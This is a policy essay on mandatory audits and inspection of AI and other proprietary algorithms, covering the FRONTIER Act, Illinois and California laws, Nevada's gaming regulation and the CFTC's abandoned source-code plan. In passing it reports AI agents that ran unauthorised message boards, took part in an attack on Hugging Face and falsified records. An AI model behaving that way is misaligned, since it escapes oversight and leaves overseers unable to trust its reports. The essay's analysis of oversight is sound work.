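The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have an annual audit, like the one in Illinois, to check whether it follows its framework. Developers with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which would close the gap that lets a vague framework pass an audit. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the assessment would be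 ongoing and the verifier would have access to unredacted material.

Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This will be hard to apply because nobody has enough experience of catastrophic accidents to show which estimate of their likelihood is right. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model is worth $50 billion to society and that the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. If one verifier puts the chance of the accident at one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes, but if the other puts it at one in ten, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails.

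Verifiers would have a strong reason to be careful, because the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An Illinois auditor faces no comparable penalty. The threat could also lead verifiers to recommend excessive precautions to protect themselves. Developers would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

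The FRONTIER Act also widens the definition of a reportable incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control of one, require no actual harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as a loss of control. OpenAI might have disputed this, because the bill covers models "made available or used" in commerce and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

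After that attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November, Trahan proposed revisions that would guarantee evaluators access. Such a guarantee matters because developers can refuse requests, as OpenAI did at first when METR sought the broader set of transcripts.

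The July text lets the official in charge raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, which could weaken the system. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the official could not extend the law to them.

The other weakness is the office that would implement the bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the post of under secretary of commerce for AI security in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and for licensing verifiers. Money is also a concern. The sponsors' earlier draft would have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year, compared with its current $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

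The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would also report every year on whether audit firms remain independent of the companies they examine.

### Testing without a power to block

OpenAI has proposed requiring the government to test the most capable models before release. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give this job to CAISI once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and its response.

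Publication would put pressure on a developer that ignored a serious warning. It would also clearly improve on the current framework under Executive Order 14409, whose rules and results are secret. But a company in a close race might accept bad publicity to release first. Officials who found an urgent danger would also have to look for another legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June.

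The deadline matters as much as the missing veto. If CAISI failed to finish in time, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but it also means that Congress could make the tests ineffective by underfunding the centre. $15 million a year is very little for testing several companies' best models.

OpenAI also wants outside organisations certified by CAISI to periodically assess both companies' internal use of powerful models and recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the development of better AI. These assessments would not depend on a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a related proposal in October. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal would give the federal government a closer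 look at AI's role in developing new models.

The proposal is narrower on incidents and would require companies to report only those involving deployed models. It would have excluded most of the attack on Hugging Face a month later, which mainly involved an unreleased model.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed an AI Safety Board that would have access to models 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz objects to the plan. The extra 15 days would help testers, but with a fixed period before release they still would not see what a company does with a model during the months of development.

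### Auditors who stay

One way to fill that gap is to keep examiners inside the company, as American bank regulators do at the largest banks. A California bill, the Assure Act, would station independent safety auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (December 2026).

Unlike METR's visitors at OpenAI, a resident examiner would already know the systems and the people, and might have noticed the agents' unauthorised message boards before the attack. But the examiner would depend on those people every day and might come to see problems as they do. Rotating examiners between companies would reduce that risk, but developers would worry about examiners carrying secrets to a competitor.

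Compulsory audits need qualified auditors, and California has started to regulate them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the verifiers in SB 813 "effectively super-auditors" because they can judge whether a system does more than the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it.

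### State laws or one federal law

Few of the parties now reject outside audits altogether. The parties disagree more about who should set the standard and whether a federal law should replace the state laws.

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2025 it opposed SB 53 alongside the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, all of which wanted a national policy instead (CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). In September 2026 it supported the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). OpenAI still wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so its position has changed less than it appears. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's June proposal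 appeared alongside the sponsors' earlier draft and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported SB 53, arguing that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other civil society groups asked for compulsory independent audits, binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already criticised the July bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

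Some supporters of audits think strong federal audit rules are worth having even if they override state laws. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" compared with the earlier draft. A single federal system would spare developers several similar audits, and the maximum federal fine for a violation lasting 30 days would be $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But if Congress overrode the state laws and the Commerce Department enforced the federal law weakly, no state could make up for it.

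Illinois has already planned for a federal law that does not preempt its own. A developer may follow designated federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and also require independent audits. A federal law that required only published frameworks and incident reports would not qualify.

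## The arguments for and against compulsory opening

The openings in the table below all came from lawsuits, public-records laws or owners' consent, and none from a law written specifically for AI. The cases therefore show what an opening can achieve, but not how well a general mandate would work.

| System | Material opened | Recipient | Compulsion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores already issued, not the formula | ProPublica, then the public | Florida's open-records law | Different error rates for black and white defendants |
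| Houston teacher scores | Some access to the code | The teachers' expert | Lawsuit | The expert could not reproduce the scores |
| New York's DNA program (FST) | Source code | A defence expert, later everyone | Court order | A hidden function that discarded data |
| STRmix | Source code | Defence experts | Criminal cases, with the makers' cooperation | A missing safeguard but no critical flaw |
| TrueAllele | Source code | Experts in *Ellis* | Court order | No public findings |
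| Epic's sepsis alarm | Scores and patients' records | Researchers at a customer's hospital | None | The alarm missed two cases in three |
| nH Predict | Documents on its design and use, and on staff incentives | The patients' lawyers | Discovery order | Nothing public yet |
| Dun & Bradstreet's credit rating | Partial information about one score | The refused customer | EU privacy law | The information contradicted the refusal |
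| BOSCO | A description and test cases; a court later ordered release of the code | Civio | Spanish transparency law | Errors, according to Civio |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code, and weights on application | Academic researchers | None, but scientists protested | Outsiders can test the published claims |
| X's ranking system | Code without the multipliers or the model | Everyone | None, but the EU had just fined X | Which actions count, but not how much |
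| OpenAI's agents | Transcripts, messages and staff | METR | None | The agents' motives, and falsified records |

The table probably overstates how often outsiders find faults, because most of the people who fought for access already suspected one. The protective order in *Ellis* makes the blank result for TrueAllele hard to interpret.

Access to source code mattered less than you would expect from the legal battles over it. ProPublica and the Michigan researchers compared scores with later outcomes without seeing a formula. New York's DNA program is the only case in the table where reading the code exposed a serious fault.

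### The right to contest a decision

Three arguments support a mandate. One starts from the person whom a decision harms:

1. Nobody should lose liberty, income or medical care through a decision they have no fair chance to contest.
2. People have no fair chance to contest an automated decision if its basis is secret.
3. Many owners will keep the basis secret unless the law makes them reveal it.

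Conclusion: the law should make owners reveal the basis of a decision to the person it affects.

Judges mostly accept that people should have a fair chance to challenge a system's results, but they disagree about what that requires. In Wisconsin, the court ruled that it was enough for Loomis to be able to check the inputs. That was not enough for the Houston teachers, who could not have verified their scores even with the code.

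Northpointe's refusal to reveal its formula supports the claim about secrecy, although STRmix's makers have been more open.

This argument supports a fairly narrow opening, which doesn't require the owner to publish anything. A refused customer needs to know which facts about her the company used and roughly what would have changed the result. If she still disputes the decision, an expert may need to examine the system. UnitedHealth's patients mainly need to know whether a person or a program decided to stop their care.

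The duty could also fall on the system's user instead of its owner, as in Houston, where the judge's remedy was for the district to drop its policy.

This argument offers little support for inspecting a frontier model before release, when nobody yet has a decision to contest.

### Errors that owners miss or do not report

A second argument is about accuracy:

1. Automated systems make harmful errors that their owners have missed or not reported.
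2. Outsiders with access find some of these errors.
3. Owners do not give enough outsiders access by choice.

Conclusion: the law should give competent outsiders access.

New York's DNA program supports all three premises. The laboratory used it in about 1,350 cases, so a single review at the start could have informed every defendant. Epic's sepsis alarm supports the first two but not the third, because the Michigan researchers already had the records they needed.

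The evidence from STRmix is more mixed, because outsiders found two of its faults without reading the code. Its makers publish a list of its faults, which costs little and helps every defendant. A law could require such a list from any company whose software produces evidence for a court.

Outsiders make mistakes too, as ProPublica did with some of its data on COMPAS. Another researcher could catch the error because the data were public, which is a reason to let outsiders publish their methods as well as their conclusions.

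The type of access should depend on the type of error outsiders are looking for. Outcome records are best for measuring error rates, code for finding an undisclosed step, and training data for finding an objective that someone has trained into a model. Outsiders also need permission to warn others about what they find. An expert who finds a fault under a strict protective order may help one defendant while hundreds of others remain unaware of it.

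### Depending on the owner's word

The third argument applies most directly to frontier developers:

1. Developers profit from releasing powerful models, while other people bear much of the risk.
2. Nobody should have to rely on a company's own judgement of a risk it profits from taking.
3. An outside examiner whom the company can turn away is not a reliable check on that judgement.

Conclusion: the law should give an independent examiner the power to check the company's claims.

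Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies in other industries at "checking their own homework", so this argument does not depend on catching a developer in a lie. They also doubt that publication alone would solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

METR's investigation supports the premise about consent, since OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, although OpenAI also let METR publish a damaging report. Some companies choose to be candid, but the public cannot know in advance which ones will, or for how long.

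The argument should cover anyone with a stake in the result, including governments, and not only those who profit. New York's DNA laboratory, a public body, inaccurately described its own program, and the NSA may want to use some of the models it assesses.

A regular, confidential examination with published conclusions would satisfy this argument. It does not require a developer to publish its weights.

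### Investment and trade secrets

Companies object that they invest in AI systems because they can stop rivals from copying them, and that they would invest less if the law forced them to open those systems. *Monsanto* supports part of this objection, because the Supreme Court accepted that a government may owe compensation if it breaks a promise of confidentiality.

But the objection assumes that rivals will see the opened material. They would if the owner had to publish it, but usually not if an inspector bound to confidentiality examined it. Defence experts have repeatedly reviewed STRmix, and it is still the most widely used program of its kind. Wexler's argument that a defendant is not a competitor applies equally to a regulator or a patient.

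Kilic adds that the United States wanted TRIPS, the 1995 international trade agreement on intellectual property, to recognise trade secrets as property, but the other negotiators did not agree. Article 39 instead protects "undisclosed information" against people who obtain it through dishonest commercial practices. A lawful inspection by a safety regulator seems unlikely to count as such a practice. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets also makes exceptions for whistleblowing and other legitimate interests.

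Still, nobody has measured how a mandate would affect investment in frontier models. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer confidential inspection to publication.

### Theft and misuse

Every extra person with a copy of a secret gives thieves another target, and someone who steals a powerful model might also be able to use it for cyberattacks. These are good reasons to limit copies, but they do not rule out an inspection at the owner's premises.

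Computer security has long had similar arguments. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this principle to AI. It concedes that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but warns against relying on this as the main defence, because outsiders can't help find flaws in a hidden system. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has had time to fix it.

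The comparison with ciphers works for some parts of an AI system but not others. Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy might learn the design of the cipher, but not the secret key. A developer can similarly reveal how it tests a model, and the model's safeguards should not depend entirely on attackers' ignorance. The weights are more like the key, because anyone who steals them has the whole model. The security argument therefore supports disclosing documents and test methods widely but keeping the weights on the owner's computers.

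### Gaming known rules

People who know how a system scores them may change the score without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, if X published how much each type of reply counts, spammers could arrange the replies that count most. The NSA's benchmark raises the same concern.

The risk that people will game an opened system depends on what the system measures. A defendant cannot change their age or past convictions to get a lower risk score. A loan applicant who pays off €2,000 of debt has probably become a safer borrower, so the bank should welcome the change. Borrowing a friend's address in a better postcode does not make an applicant a safer borrower, which is also a reason to doubt whether postcode belongs in the model.

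Gaming is a good reason to keep test questions and some cut-offs from the public, but not from a judge or an auditor, who has no score to improve. A regulator can also publish the standard a system must meet while keeping its test questions secret.

### Seeing without understanding

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can control it. They describe ten limitations of transparency. For instance, an organisation can bury the important page by releasing hundreds of reams of paper. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, and it may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. *Transparent to whom?* similarly argues that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience.

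For example, METR could not draw any confident conclusions from the first transcripts it received, and access to the Dutch benefits model would not have changed the rule on repayment.

Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions around a system as well as its inner workings. The order against UnitedHealth similarly opens staff records, but not the source code.

Busuioc and colleagues reply that transparency is meant to make information available so that others can question it, not to guarantee control. If nobody questions it, they argue, the remedy is stronger oversight. They worry that dismissing disclosure as inadequate gives owners an excuse to offer only their own explanations.

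This reply is convincing, and the two positions are closer than they seem. Ananny and Crawford accept that looking inside a system can provide insight. Both articles imply that a mandate should specify who will read the material, whether they have the skill and time, and what they can do if they find a fault. The review of New York's DNA program met these conditions because it had an expert who could read code and a judge who could exclude the evidence.

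### Auditors who are dependent or out of their depth

A compulsory audit could do harm if the auditor is weak. The company chooses and pays its auditor, who wants to be hired again, and few people know how to examine a frontier model. The public might then trust a certificate that means very little. This objection can be raised against the Illinois law.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before taking up certain work. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation,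 and the government would have the final say on its standards.

These measures would do more to reduce dependence than to address the lack of skill. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly but recognise that quality could suffer and audits could become "a checkbox exercise". A legislature can reduce this risk by phasing in the requirement, starting with the few largest developers. The delayed start in Illinois also gives firms some time to train people.

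### Abuse by the state, and help for incumbents

Officials with the power to demand access might use that power to punish a critic, help a friendly company or acquire a tool for spying. The export-control directive to Anthropic in June 2026 makes this fear credible, whatever the reasons for the directive.

But officials issued that directive without a statute on access. A statute could give developers the protections they lacked then, such as written reasons and a right of appeal, and could forbid officials to use a model for anything except the inspection. A badly written statute could make abuse easier.

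The cost of inspection may also favour large companies. A $500,000 audit costs 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 5 per cent for one that earns $10 million. Revenue thresholds like those in the state laws largely deal with this problem.

### Nevada's gambling machines

Nevada has long required companies to open proprietary software before they can sell it. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) bars casinos from offering a gambling machine to the public until the state has approved it, except in an authorised trial. The machine must have a theoretical payout of at least 75 per cent of the money staked on each type of bet, and the maker must be able to demonstrate this mathematically.

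Playing a gambling machine would be a poor way to check its jackpot odds. If a jackpot comes up once in ten million games, an inspector who plays 100,000 games has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. With access to the machine's mathematics and code, the inspector can check the odds directly.

A state law of 2011 required the commission to write rules for using private laboratories, according to its *Independent Laboratory Registration Procedures and Requirements* (2012). Approval now works as follows:

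1. The maker hires a registered laboratory, which reviews the source code and tests the machine.
2. The laboratory confirms that this code produces materially the same software as the version it tested, and records a digital fingerprint of the files.
3. It certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the machine meets the state's standards to the best of its knowledge.
4. The state's own technical staff review the submission and may require a trial in a casino.
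5. The state approves or rejects the machine.

The fingerprint helps inspectors tell whether the system they inspected is the one the public uses, a problem that also arises in AI audits.

As in Illinois, the maker chooses and pays the laboratory that examines its product, but Nevada supervises these laboratories much more closely. A laboratory may not have a financial interest in a maker or help design a machine. The state must approve its test methods and has "immediate and unfettered access" to its premises. A laboratory must report any improper attempt to influence it, and an employee who recently worked for a maker must wait a year before testing a product they were involved with there. Laboratories may still sell makers some consulting services, which leaves a possible conflict of interest.

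The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) set the state's fee for reviewing a new machine at $200 an hour. The maker must deposit at least $13,000, enough for 65 hours. Most later changes also need approval, but an online gambling company can make some minor changes after notifying the state, and then has 180 days to prepare a full submission with a laboratory's certificate. An AI regulator would also need to treat minor changes differently, because developers update their systems far more often than anyone could repeat a full audit.

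The scheme is evidence against the claim that no company will sell proprietary software if it must show inspectors the code. It also shows that inspection can be compulsory without being public, because laboratories must keep the material confidential and players see only the rules of play.

However, one of Nevada's inspectors committed the kind of abuse that opponents of access fear. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the control board, secretly altered the software on the laptops that agents used to check slot machines. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the altered software installed a cheating program that paid a jackpot after a particular sequence of coins. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that Harris later learned to predict the results of some electronic games without tampering with them. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's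 *Former Control Board worker, 'Fixer' and a woman are in 'Black Book'* adds that he used confidential source code to win a $100,000 keno game in Atlantic City. Police there arrested his accomplice before the casino paid out.

Prosecutors could trace only $42,000 in illegal jackpots but did not know the true total. A similar insider at an AI regulator could do far more damage by stealing a model. The case is a strong reason to check inspectors' tools as well as their backgrounds, and to keep model weights off government computers where possible.

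Nevada's approach to slot machines suits some AI systems better than others. Its inspectors have a precise standard, the 75 per cent rule, and the code they read determines the odds. BOSCO is similar, because its code can be compared with the law. A frontier model has no equivalent standard, and its behaviour cannot be read from its source code in the same way. Even for slot machines, the regulation states that approval does not certify that a device is safe.

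### The plan for trading firms' source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, tried to get access to source code and gave up. It had reason to worry about automated trading. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share and futures prices plunged and recovered very quickly, and in 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

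In December 2015 the CFTC proposed that certain automated trading firms register with it, keep records of their source code and hand the code over on request. The law firm Cadwalader (2016) explains that staff could have requested the code without the commissioners' approval. After strong opposition, the CFTC revised the plan in November 2016. Under the revision, staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a formal demand for records, and the commissioners would have to vote on it.

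One commissioner still objected. *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) pointed out that the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena, which also took a vote. But a firm could challenge the scope and timing of a subpoena, while it would have no say over a special call. Giancarlo also noted that nothing in the plan stopped the staff who obtained the code from passing it to the enforcement division.

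Giancarlo did not trust the government to keep the code safe. Hackers had recently taken 21.5 million personnel records from the federal Office of Personnel Management. A denial-of-service attack had crashed the CFTC's servers a few hours after the agency announced it would go ahead with the revised plan. He suggested that officials could read code at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and return it afterwards, but the plan required none of this.

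Some firms also used trading software from outside vendors. The plan made these firms responsible for producing code they did not control, and the vendors had already said they would refuse to hand it over. A hospital or insurer would face the same problem if an AI law required it to produce a vendor's secrets, so the duty has to fall on whoever holds the material.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records a three-to-two vote to abandon the plan. The majority rejected any requirement to produce source code without a subpoena and instead proposed three general principles on risk for exchanges. One dissenter, Dan Berkovitz, admitted that parts of the original plan "may have been a bridge too far" but thought others were worth keeping. The other, Rostin Behnam, argued that the new principles did little and that firm rules on risk controls could have prevented a tenfold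 surge of data in one futures market in 2019.

The plan never took effect, so it cannot show whether inspection would have led to leaks or discouraged investment. It does show that a regulator can lose the argument by asking for code before settling how the code will be protected and how owners can object. Nevada's rules settle more of these details by specifying who reads the code, what the reader is checking and who supervises the reader.

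The CFTC kept its subpoena power, which may be enough to investigate a suspected offence. But that power is less useful for finding errors before they cause losses, which is the main purpose of an annual audit.

### A statute or a condition of purchase

A government can also get access by refusing to buy systems that don't provide it. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public purchasing, with the strictest terms for high-stakes uses such as health and defence.

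A county that wants a tool to score defendants for bail could use its contract to require the vendor to show each defendant the formula and the answers behind the score, and to let defence experts test a working copy. The contract could also require the vendor to give a university the scores every year, so that researchers could compare them with later arrests. If the vendor refused, the county could choose another supplier or use a simple public formula, since researchers have found some that predict about as well as COMPAS.

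This approach avoids several objections to a mandate. A vendor that accepts the terms in return for payment would struggle to claim that the government had taken its property. The trade agreements that restrict demands for source code leave public buyers free to negotiate for it. And the county can ask for what suits a bail tool, whereas a statute has to cover many kinds of system.

But an agency may not want access, or may care more about the price. New York's contract for its parole tool shows how much a buyer can give up, and smaller agencies may have too little bargaining power to insist on access. A contract normally gives rights only to the parties that signed it, so defendants could enforce the terms only if the contract gave them that right.

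A legislature can fix much of this by requiring every agency to include the same terms in its contracts, as Connecticut already does to protect the public's right to records. Vendors would then find it harder to play one small buyer off against another. The requirement would bind only agencies, so vendors could still keep their secrets by giving up public customers. It would cover risk scores, teacher ratings and commercial DNA software. It would not have opened FST or BOSCO, because public bodies created both. Public-records law would still have to cover software that governments write themselves.

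Governments find it harder to use purchasing contracts to oversee decisions made by private companies. UnitedHealth is a private insurer, but it provides Medicare benefits through a public programme, so the government could require insurers in that programme to publish how often they refuse care and how often patients win on appeal. The government has no such contract with a bank that rejects a loan applicant.

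Government purchasing is weakest against the risks of frontier models, because a developer can turn down government business and still release a dangerous model to everyone else. A contract for a finished product may also give the buyer no right to examine models the company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. An outside examiner would need the developer's consent or a statute to inspect those models.
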